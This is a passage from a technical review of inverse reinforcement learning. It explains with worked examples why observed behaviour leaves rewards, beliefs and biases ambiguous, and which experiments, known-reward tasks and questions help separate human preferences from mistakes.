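The researchers reduced the computation needed for planning in several ways. They divided the world into regions, merged stretches of road with only one way out, and started each calculation from the best route to the destination. They also used soft Q-values for only the first H steps, and assumed that the driver takes the single best route after that. At H = 0 the model treats the driver as a perfect planner, at H = 1 it matches Ramachandran and Amir's choice rule, and with no limit on H it becomes maximum entropy IRL. The best setting was H = 10.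 Its main gain was speed, since it trained 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL but was only 0.4% more accurate for cars than the next-best IRL method.

For car journeys, just under 50% of the suggested routes exactly matched the driver's, compared with 43% for a system that used travel time and hand-tuned penalties. The study reports this as a 16% relative increase. The method produces one reward function and no posterior, so it can't show which other preferences would explain the same trips.

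One road in Nottingham shows how such a reward can misrepresent preferences. The map data marked the road as private because it had a gate, but the gate was never closed and drivers used the road freely. The method compensated for this error in the map by fitting a large positive reward to the gated stretch. This corrected the suggested route, although the drivers presumably had no special liking for the gate.

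The trips also came from people using the app's navigation, so some drivers were probably following its suggestions. The researchers acknowledge that the model will learn some rewards that don't reflect users' true preferences. This may matter little for recommending routes, but it would matter to a city planner who wanted to know why people avoid a road.

### Correct beliefs by default

The Google Maps method plans on an explicit road network. Other large-scale methods are model-free and learn from recorded transitions without estimating a transition model. They use the value of the recorded next state in place of the sum over T when they subtract to turn Q-values into rewards. This saves computation and helps when nobody can write down T.

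Rawat and Rust point out that these methods implicitly assume rational expectations, the economists' term for beliefs that match the true probabilities. The methods interpret a person's choices using recorded next states, which come from the real world, so they in effect set T̂ equal to T. A very large λ in Wei and colleagues' prior has much the same effect for recorded transitions.

Suppose the observer knows that the woman at the corner values a café lunch at 10 and a canteen lunch at 5, and wants to infer how much she dislikes queuing. Her choices imply a Q-value of 2 for turning in. She thinks the café is shut, so she expects to end up in the canteen, and the correct calculation is 2 − 0.8 × 5 = −2. The model-free calculation instead uses other customers' visits, which show that people who turn in get a table three times in four, and gives 2 − 0.8 × 8.75 = −5. Seeing more visits would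 make the observer more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

Rawat and Rust describe a study of serialised fiction that shows why the assumption is tempting. Readers decide after each chapter whether to go on, based on what they expect from the next one. Those expectations are hard to specify, so the researchers instead used the text of the chapters that actually followed. If a reader gives up just before a story improves because she expects it to stay dull, this approach may underestimate how much she enjoys good chapters.

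Variational inference over Q-values can make the same assumption. In continuous environments, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also estimates the next state's value from recorded transitions, so its posterior includes uncertainty about the reward but not about whether the demonstrator understood her situation. An observer who suspects that the demonstrator held a false belief needs an explicit T̂, even if that means simplifying the rest of the problem.

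| Unknown parameters | Cost of planning | Is the full posterior needed? | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about four | Low | Yes | Grid |
| Dozens | Low | Yes | MCMC over rewards, from several starting points |
| Dozens | High | Yes | MCMC over Q-values |
| Too many to sample | High | An approximation with one peak is enough | Variational inference over Q-values |
| A short list of goals | High | Only over the list | Sequential Monte Carlo with partial plans |
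| Goals and beliefs that are hard to list | No usable planner | Only over the suggested explanations | Language model with Bayes' rule |
| Millions | High | No | Search for one reward function |

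## Finding out what the behaviour cannot reveal

Even if an observer could watch someone forever and compute the posterior exactly, several reward functions might fit the behaviour equally well. The reward function would then be only partially identifiable. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this need not matter to an engineer who only wants to copy the behaviour. It does matter to an observer who is trying to learn what the person wants.

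### Two reward functions, one behaviour

This ambiguity arises even when the demonstrator has accurate beliefs and plans well. For example, a man spends his day off in a café and the library next door. Each hour he either stays where he is or moves to the other building. Staying in the café for an hour is worth 1 to him, everything else is worth 0, and his discount factor γ is 0.5.

Reward shaping assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state and changes the rewards to

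R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The table uses a potential of 0 for the café and 4 for the library.

| State and action | R | R′ | Q-value under R | Q-value under R′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café, stay | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Café, move | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Library, stay | 0 | −2 | 0.5 | −3.5 |
| Library, move | 0 | −4 | 1 | −3 |

Under R′, leaving the café gives twice the immediate reward of staying. But if he comes straight back, he loses 4 an hour later, which at γ = 0.5 exactly cancels the 2 he got for leaving. Shaping lowers both Q-values in a state by the same amount, so the gap between them is still 1.5 in the café and 0.5 in the library. At β = 1, the predictions are therefore the same under either reward function: he stays in the café 82% of the time and leaves the library 62% of the time.

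R and R′ lead to different predictions if the library is locked and a man who sets out for it ends up back in the café. Under R, staying is worth 2 and setting out is worth 1. Under R′, he collects the loan every hour and never reaches the library to repay it, so staying is worth 3 and setting out is worth 4. An observer who had fitted R′ would therefore expect him to spend most of the day setting out for the locked library.

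The problem arises because the bonus is attached to the action. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) describes the original 1999 version of shaping, in which the bonus depends on the state the person actually reaches. A failed trip to the library would then earn nothing, and R and R′ would agree in any environment. But as long as every trip succeeds, the observer can't tell whether the man is getting 2 for setting out or for arriving.

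Both reward functions still predict the same behaviour after some changes. If the café starts charging and this lowers his reward for staying by 1, he becomes indifferent between all his options under both. Adding the same known amount to both reward functions keeps them equivalent, provided that the transition model and γ stay the same. Rawat and Rust cite research showing that some other predictions about new circumstances also hold for every reward function that fits the observed behaviour.

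Cao and colleagues worked out the full set of equivalent reward functions for a demonstrator who uses soft Q-values, assuming that the observer knows β, γ and the transition model:

R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Here v can be any function of the state, and it is the soft value of each state under that reward function. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) free numbers, which leaves n undetermined. A perfect expert reveals even less, since her choices show which action is best but not by how much.

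A deadline can remove most of this ambiguity. Suppose both buildings close after two hours and the observer knows that nothing afterwards matters to the man. His choices in the last hour depend only on immediate rewards. His choices in the hour before show how much he prefers starting the last hour in the café to starting it in the library. Together, these choices determine all four rewards, except for a constant added to every one. Cao and colleagues prove this for tasks of fixed length in which the rewards stay the same and the available actions lead to sufficiently varied paths. This method wouldn't work if the man had to change buildings every hour and could choose only what to do there.

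### More unknowns than the policy can settle

So far the observer has known γ and what the demonstrator believes. Rawat and Rust give a formula for the number of unknowns when the observer knows neither. For a problem with 10 states and 4 actions, it gives:

| Unknown | Number |
|---|---|
| Discount factor | 1 |
| Rewards, with one action's reward fixed in each state | 10 × 3 = 30 |
| Transition model | 10 × 10 × 4 = 400 |
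| Total | 431 |

The policy contains 10 × 3 = 30 free numbers, however long the observer watches. The count of 431 unknowns is slightly too high, because the probabilities of the next states must add up to 1, which reduces it to 391.

If the observer knows γ and the demonstrator's beliefs, 30 numbers determine the 30 unknown rewards, so the answer is unique. But this depends on fixing one reward in each state correctly, an assumption that Rawat and Rust call "far from innocuous". In the café example, an observer who sets the reward for staying to 0 in both buildings will conclude that moving to the café has a reward of 1 and leaving it has a reward of −2. These rewards fit the man's behaviour perfectly, but they imply that he enjoys arriving at the café and gets nothing from sitting in it.

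When the beliefs are unknown too, a perfect fit says nothing about them. Setting v to 0 in Cao and colleagues' formula removes the transition model:

R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s)

Suppose the man stays in the café 80% of the time and β is 1. The formula gives rewards of log 0.8 = −0.22 for staying and log 0.2 = −1.61 for moving. Their exponentials are 0.8 and 0.2, which add up to 1, so the soft value of the café is log 1 = 0. The same calculation gives 0 for the library. Since both places have a soft value of 0, his Q-values equal his immediate rewards, and the Boltzmann rule gives back 80% and 20%.

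This reward function therefore predicts the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly, whether the observer assumes he thinks the library is open, locked or demolished. With hard Q-values, subtracting the largest logarithm in each state has the same effect.

If rewards can take any value, the best achievable likelihood is the same for every subjective model. If one subjective model has a higher posterior probability than another, the difference must therefore come from the prior.

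Restricting the possible rewards can let the observer learn about the demonstrator's beliefs from the data. Suppose the observer assumes that a café lunch is worth the same to the woman at the corner every day, and sees her go in only when the café's lights are on. A fixed taste for the café can't explain this pattern, but a belief that depends on the lights can.

### A planner for every reward function

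Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and he can beat her only if he holds one particular pair of tens. This is unlikely, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls, matching his bet so that they compare hands. Perhaps she wants his money and trusts the odds. Or perhaps she wants to charm him by letting him win, and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. The two explanations give her exactly opposite rewards, and calling is sensible under both.

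Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use this hand to illustrate a general problem. They divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the rewards into a policy, π = p(R). The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, many pairs of planner and reward function produce that policy:

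| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Follows π whatever the rewards are | 0 everywhere |
| Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π does, otherwise 0 |
| Picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π does, otherwise 0 |
| The person's real planner, but treating every reward as its opposite | The person's real rewards with the signs reversed |

Any reward function is compatible with the demonstrator's behaviour, because the planner that turns rewards into behaviour may ignore the reward. Observing more environments doesn't help, since the policy π already specifies what the demonstrator does in every situation. Without assumptions about the planner, whatever an assistant does, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

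When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any program for a planner and its rewards can also compute the policy, and a few extra lines turn that policy into one of the first three pairs in the table. These pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair possible. Reversing the signs of a sensible pair also adds very little length to its program.

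They also argue that the sensible pair is probably much longer, because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of the planner would have to include such differences.

This last step is weaker than the rest, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer it only as a conjecture. Human behaviour is complicated, and the shortest way to generate it may be through real wants and biases. The sensible pair would then be the shortest of all, if only by a few lines. A similar construction works in physics, where a "law" that lists everything that has ever happened need be only slightly longer than the theory that generates the list, yet physicists still prefer the theory. The reversed pair is harder to dismiss, because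 a program that looks for the lowest total reward is no longer than one that looks for the highest.

Armstrong and Mindermann think the task may still be possible, because people constantly judge what others want and when they are making mistakes, and they often agree. People must therefore share assumptions beyond simplicity, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. One is that people tend to move towards what they want, which an observer builds in by allowing only positive values of β. If negative values were allowed, the observer couldn't distinguish a man who prefers café B by 1 with β = 1 from a man who prefers café A by 1 with β = −1, since both would choose B 73% of the time.

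The models of false belief and temptation rely on similar assumptions. They allow for a few familiar kinds of error but leave out people who systematically act against their own goals. These assumptions are reasonable, but the behaviour can't confirm them. Some also vary between people. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

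### Tastes behind a discount curve

Ambiguity also affects an assistant that wants to ignore someone's impatience. Suppose a woman with hyperbolic discounting and k = 1 can stop for a donut worth 6 or walk on to a café, where she will eat one step later. Two explanations of her tastes are:

| Reward for walking | Reward for café lunch | Value of the café route to her now | Value without discounting |
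|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8/2 = 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Both explanations predict that she stops for the donut 88% of the time at β = 1. Without discounting, the café route is worth more than the donut under the first explanation but not under the second. Evans and colleagues propose that an assistant serve her undiscounted rewards. That requires knowing which explanation is right, and her choices don't show it.

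Skalse and Abate prove that the problem is general for tasks that have finitely many states and actions and always end within a fixed number of steps. The demonstrator follows the Boltzmann rule, using the Q-values of either a naive or a sophisticated planner. Even if the observer knows β, the discount function and the transition model, the demonstrator's policy determines those Q-values only up to a number Φ(s) subtracted from the Q-value of every action in state s. For any choice of these numbers, some reward function produces the shifted Q-values, and the observer can find it by working backwards from the end of the task. Unlike with exponential discounting, no simple formula gives the new rewards directly.

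They also show when this matters. Suppose the demonstrator's choices affect the chance of reaching at least one state before the task ends, and she multiplies a reward one step away by w. Then, for any γ other than w and whatever her true rewards are, another reward function fits her behaviour equally well but has a different best policy under exponential discounting with that γ. The woman's w is 1/2, so the result covers γ = 1 (no discounting). If γ equals w, they prove only that the problem occurs in some environments, provided her discounting isn't exponential over the length of the task.

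This second result also covers resolute planners, who keep to their first plan. Skalse and Abate haven't worked out exactly which rewards are equivalent for these planners, because their choices can depend on the time as well as the state.

In the donut example, the observer could rule out the second explanation by assuming that walking carries no reward. This assumption is often plausible, but it is wrong for people who enjoy walking.

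### Keeping every reward function that fits

An observer can also report the feasible reward set, which is all the reward functions that fit the behaviour, instead of choosing one. For a perfect expert, this set contains every reward function under which her behaviour is optimal.

Kim and colleagues, who proposed learning from demonstrators using only a limit on how far each falls short, extended the idea to groups with no perfect expert in May 2026. The demonstrators must share one reward function. For each of them, the observer keeps the reward functions that satisfy

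best possible total − demonstrator's total ≤ ε

where ε is that demonstrator's limit. The feasible set contains the reward functions that pass every such test. To give the limits a fixed scale, Kim and colleagues require the rewards to be at least 0 and add up to 1.

Suppose there are three cafés, A, B and C. Ann always eats at A and loses at most 0.2 per lunch compared with the best café. Ben always eats at B and loses at most 0.1. Their choices rule out C being worth 1 and the others nothing, but are consistent with rewards of about 0.23 for A, 0.33 for B and 0.43 for C. So C may be the best café even though neither of them goes there.

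Another demonstrator, Cath, eats at A and B equally often. Her largest possible loss under any reward function still in the set is 0.15, the average of Ann's and Ben's limits. Knowing only that she loses at most 0.15 therefore rules out none of these reward functions, but a limit of 0.1 would rule out some. Kim and colleagues prove that, in general, a new demonstrator shrinks the set exactly when her limit is below her largest possible loss under the reward functions still in it.

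Checking that condition requires a search through the set, so they also give a quicker test that is sufficient but not necessary. Let m be the number of state–action pairs that earlier demonstrators have used, and α the share of the new demonstrator's time that she spends on other pairs, with later time discounted. Her data help if her limit is below α/m. With m = 20 and α = 0.3, she passes the test if her limit is below 0.015. The test works because one feasible reward function gives a reward of 1/20 for every pair already used and nothing for the rest. Earlier demonstrators get the maximum reward under this function, but the newcomer falls short by 30% of 1/20, or 0.015, so a limit below 0.015 rules the function out.

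If the observer doesn't know the limits, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while tracking validation performance and how badly the learned rewards violate the constraints. This process can show that the limits conflict, but limits that don't conflict may still be wrong.

However many demonstrators there are, the feasible set includes a reward function that gives the same reward for everything, because every demonstrator is optimal under it. To choose a more useful one, Kim and colleagues look for the feasible reward function under which the demonstrators most outperform a policy known to be poor. Their results therefore also depend on this extra information.

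One test of the method used a 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each simulated demonstrator knew only one shortcut. The error was how far the truly best policy fell short under the learned rewards. It dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty, while the error of a maximum entropy method barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. A group whose members know different parts of the task can therefore reveal good behaviour that none of them shows alone.

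### Checking a posterior for ambiguity

In a joint posterior, this kind of ambiguity often appears as a ridge, which is a line or curve of parameter values that fit almost equally well. The student, for example, values café B at b × R(B), where b is the probability he assigns to B being open. With A worth 1 and β = 2, as before, suppose he goes to each café on 50 days out of 100, so the product is about 1. On a grid with b = 1, 0.5 or 0.25 and R(B) = 1, 2 or 4, the points (b = 1, R(B) = 1), (0.5, 2) and (0.25, 4) share almost all the posterior probability.

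Averaging the three points obscures this. If they are equally probable, the averages are b = 0.58 and R(B) = 2.33, but a student with those values would pick B 67% of the time, not 50%.

An observer can look for such problems in five steps:

1. Plot the joint posterior for each pair of parameters, on a grid fine enough not to break up a ridge.
2. Simulate ten times as much data from the best-fitting point and compute the posterior again. The uncertainty about a parameter that the data can settle should shrink to roughly a third. A ridge gets narrower but not shorter.
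3. Repeat the calculation with several reasonable priors.
4. Work out the best decision at each end of any ridge.
5. Relax the model's restrictions one at a time, for example by letting the walk to a café carry its own reward.

The student fails the third check. With equal priors, each of the three values of R(B) has a probability of one third. An observer who starts out 80% sure that b = 1 ends up 80% sure that R(B) = 1, and one who starts out 80% sure that b = 0.25 ends up 80% sure that R(B) = 4. Observing more lunches of the same kind won't change these probabilities.

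The fourth check shows whether the ambiguity matters. If b = 1, there is no point in telling him that B is open. If b = 0.25, he would gain 3 each day he switched from A to B. But along the whole ridge, he likes B about as much as A or more, because b can't be more than 1 and so R(B) can't be much less than 1.

The fifth check is needed because the others compare only the explanations already in the model. A grid with b fixed at 1 would show no ridge here and would put nearly all the probability on R(B) = 1. Similarly, a grid with only positive values of β can't show that reversed preferences would fit just as well.

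## Collecting evidence that separates preferences from mistakes

To tell whether the student dislikes café B or thinks it is shut, the observer needs a situation in which the two explanations predict different choices. Watching more of his usual lunches can't provide one. The observer can create one by changing the student's surroundings, giving him a task with a known reward, correcting his beliefs or asking him well-chosen questions. Each method relies on an assumption about the student, so it helps only if that assumption is safer than the one it replaces.

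### Changing the environment

R and R′, the two reward functions for the man who divides his day between a café and a library, predict the same behaviour while the library is open. When it is locked, at β = 1, he stays in the café 73% of the time under R and 27% under R′. If he stays for seven hours out of ten, the odds of R over R′ increase by a factor of about 55.

How far could an experimenter take this? Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start by setting aside the ambiguity that no experiment can remove. Adding a constant to every reward, or changing the scale, leaves a perfect planner's behaviour the same everywhere, so they treat these as differences in units. They then imagine an experimenter who can choose any transition model:

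1. Offer the demonstrator direct choices between pairs of states, keep the winners, and repeat until only the best state is left. Find the worst state in the same way.
2. In every other state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states.
3. Raise or lower the odds of the gamble, halving the range each time, to find the point at which the demonstrator is indifferent.

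If the best state is worth 1 and the worst 0, the chance of winning at that point equals the reward of the state. One environment can test many states at once. With 100 states, the observer needs seven environments to find the best state, seven to find the worst, and seven more to narrow every other reward to a range less than 0.01 wide. This requires the observer to see what the demonstrator would do in every state, and the demonstrator must never choose wrongly.

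Real experimenters have less control, so Amin and Singh also give a method for choosing from a limited list of environments. For each environment, the experimenter calculates how many of the remaining reward functions would be ruled out by the least informative response, then picks the environment where that number is largest. This method needs only a logarithmic factor more environments than the best possible strategy.

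In simulations, the experimenter could build walls in a 10 × 10 maze where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With only one maze, even the best estimate was off by more than 5 for at least one square, because an agent that always walks to the best square reveals little about the others. Walls can put the best square far from the agent and leave another one close. If the agent then goes to the closer square, that square must be worth something too.

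### How different the environments must be

Cao and colleagues proved that two environments can settle the rewards, up to a constant, if their transition models or discount factors differ enough. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this condition into a test that an observer can run. Behaviour in a single environment leaves one free number v(s) for each state. The reward is the same in both environments, so

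(1/β) log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′ | s, a) v₁(s′) = (1/β) log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s′ | s, a) v₂(s′)

With n states and k actions, this gives nk equations for 2n unknowns. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant exactly when the matrix of coefficients has rank 2n − 1. The café and library make two states, so the rank must be 3. An open day and a locked day together give rank 3, provided that anyone already in the library can still stay or leave.

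Small differences can be enough. Two 100-square grids passed even though they differed only in that moves went in a random direction 20% of the time in one and 40% in the other.

Some rewards stay hidden however many environments the observer tries. If the state includes the weather, a woman's love of sunshine adds the same bonus to all her options on a sunny day, so it never affects what she does. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever part of the state changes independently of everything else, including the demonstrator's actions. An assistant may not need to know these rewards. In a simulated grid with wind, four environments were enough to find the best policy for any other pattern of wind, even though they didn't reveal the full reward function.

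These guarantees all assume that the demonstrator understands each new environment. Suppose nobody tells the man that the library is locked. He plans as if it were open, so he stays in the café 82% of the time under either reward function. His behaviour therefore carries no new information. But an observer who thinks the man knows about the lock will take his staying as strong evidence for R, even if R′ is true.

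The rank test should therefore use the transition models the demonstrator believes in. If he thinks the library is open on both days, the rank is only 2. Rolland and colleagues give a safety margin for errors in the estimated transition models, but it is meant for an observer with limited samples and doesn't correct the demonstrator's misunderstandings.

Gambles have the same weakness. If a demonstrator treats a probability q as though it were q², she chooses a gamble over a café worth 0.6 only when her chance of winning is above 0.77. The observer concludes that the café is worth 0.77, and observing more gambles only makes this wrong estimate more precise.

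### Tasks with a known reward

The student's doubts about café B would be easier to see in a task where the observer already knows what he wants. Suppose he earns £1 for each parcel he delivers to A and £3 for each one he delivers to B, but nothing if B is shut. If he cares only about the money and takes every parcel to A, he must think that B has less than a one-in-three chance of being open.

This reveals his mistake but little about his taste in lunches. If the deliveries convince the observer that he gives B a 10% chance of being open, the probability that he would much prefer B rises only from 18% to 25%, because someone who thinks B is probably shut will usually eat at A even if he loves the food at B.

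Reddy and colleagues used known rewards to learn people's beliefs about how controls work. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the whole planning process without specifying which biases it might contain. Their planner was a neural network that took an environment and a reward function and produced a policy. They trained it in two ways:

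- **With known rewards:** the network learned from 7,000 policies whose rewards the researchers supplied. They then kept the network fixed and searched for the rewards that best explained 1,000 other policies.
- **Without known rewards:** the network first learned to imitate a simulated optimal planner. The researchers then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 policies. This assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

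The simulated demonstrators moved around 14 × 14 grids with seven rewarded squares. One was optimal, two discounted hyperbolically (one naive and one sophisticated), one looked only a few steps ahead, and two were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each also had a version with Boltzmann noise, making twelve in all. The researchers planned with the inferred rewards and measured how much of the best possible true reward this earned:

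| Observer's model | All twelve demonstrators | Optimal, no noise | Naive discounter with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to assume optimal choice | 67.0% | 87.3% | 52.8% |
| Network trained to assume Boltzmann choice | 79.7% | 73.9% | 77.3% |
| Network trained with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 98.5% |
| Exact planner, no learned bias | 71.9% | 98.1% | 47.7% |

The network trained without known rewards averaged about 85%, so learning the biases helped. However, Shah and colleagues concluded that replacing an exact planner with an approximate neural network hurt performance more than learning the biases improved it. This is true for the optimal demonstrator, but across all twelve demonstrators the exact planner did worse than the learned planner, mainly because it failed on most of the noisy ones. An exact planner with a sensible noise model might have beaten both.

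The experiment also shows why the assumption of near-optimality matters. When the researchers skipped the initial training on an optimal planner and fitted everything together, the model predicted the optimal demonstrator's moves in new mazes 72% of the time, compared with about 63% with that training. But planning with the rewards this model inferred earned only 2.6% of the possible total, so it had learned almost nothing about the demonstrator's preferences despite predicting the moves better.

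Known-reward training works only if a person has the same biases in the training tasks as in the task of interest. It also needs far more data than most people could supply, since it used 7,000 policies, each specifying what the demonstrator would do in every square.

### What tennis servers seem to believe

Professional tennis players want to win, so their reward is nearly known. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) used this to estimate what elite servers believe. Their main analysis covers ten server-receiver pairs, each with 1,050 to 2,372 observed serves. The server aims at the receiver's left, right or body. He needs to judge how likely each serve is to land in, and how likely he is to win the rally if it does.

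The researchers first estimated these chances from the recorded outcomes. They then looked for beliefs that would make the servers' choices a good way to win while fitting those outcomes as well as possible. The resulting beliefs are a compromise between the servers' choices and the outcomes.

If servers were planning for the whole service game, many would have to be very pessimistic. On that assumption, Andy Murray's serves to Novak Djokovic made sense only if he thought he had a 58% chance of winning the game, but he won 72% of the time. In seven of the ten pairings, a model in which the server thinks only about the current point or serve gave the best balance of fit and simplicity.

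But Anderson and colleagues blame most of the loss on wrong beliefs rather than on thinking only one point ahead, because with correct beliefs, planning only for the current point would lower a server's chance of winning a game by at most one percentage point compared with planning for the whole game. They estimate that the best strategy would raise Rafael Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71% to 92% if Djokovic didn't adapt, though they say he eventually would.

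Other evidence suggests that the players make smaller mistakes. In equilibrium, every serve direction wins equally often, so a server can't gain by switching. In *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) examined nearly half a million serves and found that men's win rates were very close to this prediction. Anderson and colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to muscle memory, the effect of the previous serves' directions on the next one. They reject equal chances of winning a point in nine of their ten pairings when they account for muscle memory, but in two when they leave it out.

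But the researchers found statistically significant evidence in only two pairings that muscle memory affects the outcome of a serve at all. Some of the apparent mistakes may come from fitting a flexible model to limited data. The gains persisted when they varied the estimated chances at random, but they centred the variations on the same estimates.

Even with a known reward, the method needs restrictions on how the beliefs can vary, as Rawat and Rust note. And if a player enjoys hitting a particular serve, an observer who assumes he cares only about winning will mistake this taste for a false belief about how well the serve works.

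### Telling the demonstrator and watching again

An observer who can change the student's belief about café B may not need to infer it. Suppose the observer tells him that B is open, and he eats there on the next three days. As before, a lunch at A is worth 1 to him and β is 2.

| Lunch at B is worth | Probability before telling him | Chance he picks B once he knows it is open | Probability after three lunches at B |
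|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 12% | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 50% | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 98% | 0.83 |

The observer gets the last column by cubing each chance, multiplying the result by the unrounded probability from before the lunches, and normalising. After three lunches, an unlikely explanation has become the leading one. The observer still hasn't settled why he ate at A earlier, but didn't have to, because it is no longer necessary to know exactly how doubtful he was.

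If he had gone back to A on all three days, the probability that B is worth 3 to him would have fallen to about 0.0002%. That figure holds only if he heard and believed the message. If there is a one-in-five chance that he didn't, and still thinks B is probably shut, three lunches at A leave the probability at about 4%. Even with that doubt, three lunches at B still give a probability of 83%, because he would be unlikely to go there if he thought it was shut.

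He may also go to B because he is curious or because he takes the message as a recommendation. The observer can make the message seem less like a recommendation by telling him that both cafés are open, and can allow for curiosity by giving more weight to his later lunches.

The observer can also detect temptation by giving the demonstrator information. Suppose the observer shows the naive walker how often she stops for a donut on her way to the café. If she then takes the longer route that avoids the donut shop, she probably wanted the café all along, since someone who preferred donuts would have no reason to walk further.

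### Choosing the most informative demonstration

Demonstrations take people's time, so the observer should ask for the ones that teach the most. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank possible situations by their expected information gain. For a situation ξ and a demonstration τ, this is

EIG(ξ) = average of [log P(τ | R, ξ) − log P(τ | ξ)]

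The observer estimates the average by drawing reward functions from the current posterior and simulating the demonstrations each would produce. The result equals the observer's uncertainty about what the person will do, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the observer knew the reward function.

Telling the student that B is open and then watching one lunch gives 0.95 − 0.58 = 0.37 bits of information about how much he values B (one bit is the information in a fair coin toss). Watching another lunch without telling him gives about 0.005 bits. However, an observer who assumes he already knows B is open would calculate the same gain for both and see no reason to tell him. An observer therefore can't use information gain to identify a test for a mistake that the behavioural model leaves out.

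The second term in the subtraction matters because behaviour can be unpredictable without being informative. Bajgar and colleagues' simulated grid had a "jail" square that the demonstrator could never leave. Every action there had the same effect, so the demonstrator chose at random. An earlier method started demonstrations in the situations where actions were most uncertain, so it selected only the jail and gained no information from the demonstrations.

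On this grid and another with random rewards, choosing starting squares by expected information gain left less uncertainty about the reward and led to better policies than choosing them at random. A whole demonstration taught the observer more than a single action, but for the same total number of actions, single actions in separately chosen squares taught it more than whole demonstrations. Which to ask for depends on how much effort each takes. Driving in a simulator for a minute is probably easier than saying what you would do in hundreds of unrelated snapshots. The demonstrators in these tests were simulated and followed the Boltzmann rule with a known β.

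### Aiming questions at what people overlooked

When someone has struggled to demonstrate part of a task, asking for another demonstration may not help. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, instead have the robot show two movements and ask which the person prefers. For example, someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may keep it away from a laptop but forget about the people nearby. The robot can then be confident but wrong about how much distance from people matters.

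The robot identifies the neglected features from the variation between demonstrations, as in the researchers' earlier work. It discards its estimates for those features, keeps what it learned about the others, and assumes that objects such as an apple on the table are irrelevant. It then picks the question with the highest expected information gain. Because its remaining uncertainty is mostly about the neglected features, it tends to choose movements that differ in them. It also tells the person which features to focus on.

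In simulations, this starting point beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a study with people, the starting point and the explanations each improved the learned rewards, and they worked better together. But the robot assumes that people follow its request completely, so it sets β to 0 for every feature it hasn't mentioned. If it asks only about distance from people and someone rejects a movement because it passes too close to the laptop, the robot will attribute the choice to the distance from people.

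A robot can also learn by changing what the person has to do next. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues look for moments when people with different goals would act differently (*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, 2026). Making pancakes and making muffins both start with mixing batter, so a robot learns little about someone's goal by watching them mix. If the robot helps with the batter, the person reaches for a frying pan or a muffin tin sooner.

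The robot plans several moves ahead, balancing what it could learn about people's goals against progress on the task. Ghose and colleagues tested the method in a cooking task with up to 30 meals and in a game of hide-and-seek, in simulation and with real robots. The method identified people's goals earlier and more accurately than the methods they compared it with.

The robot starts with a list of possible goals and a set of reasonable ways to pursue each one, and it assumes that the person doesn't change goals midway. Someone who picks up a muffin tin by mistake will therefore mislead the robot, unless the set includes such mistakes. Getting people to reveal their goals sooner speeds up the inference but doesn't correct a poor model of how they behave.

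### Comparing unfinished attempts

Developers often learn rewards by showing people two short clips of a robot and asking which they prefer. The usual model scores each clip by the total reward within it. But a viewer may also judge a clip by what she expects to happen after it ends, and she may be wrong about that.

Suppose a robot stands on square 1 of a row numbered 0 to 5. Square 5 has treasure that gives a reward of 10, and each step gives a reward of −1. In clip A the robot moves one step left, and in clip B it moves two steps right. Clip A has the higher reward so far, −1 against −2, but most people would prefer B because the robot ends closer to the treasure. Someone would prefer A if they thought a step left from square 0 led to square 5.

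Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, use a similar example to argue for scoring clips by the bootstrapped return:

score = Σ r(s, a) + V(last state)

V is the future reward that the viewer expects after the clip ends, whether or not she is right.

| Viewer's belief | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| The row wraps round | −1 + 9 = 8 | −2 + 8 = 6 |
| There is a wall on the left | −1 + 5 = 4 | −2 + 8 = 6 |

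Both viewers have the same rewards and differ only in V. An observer who knows about the wall and assumes that the viewer does too would have to explain a preference for A by a large reward on the left. Fitting r and V separately allows the observer to attribute that preference to the viewer's expectations instead.

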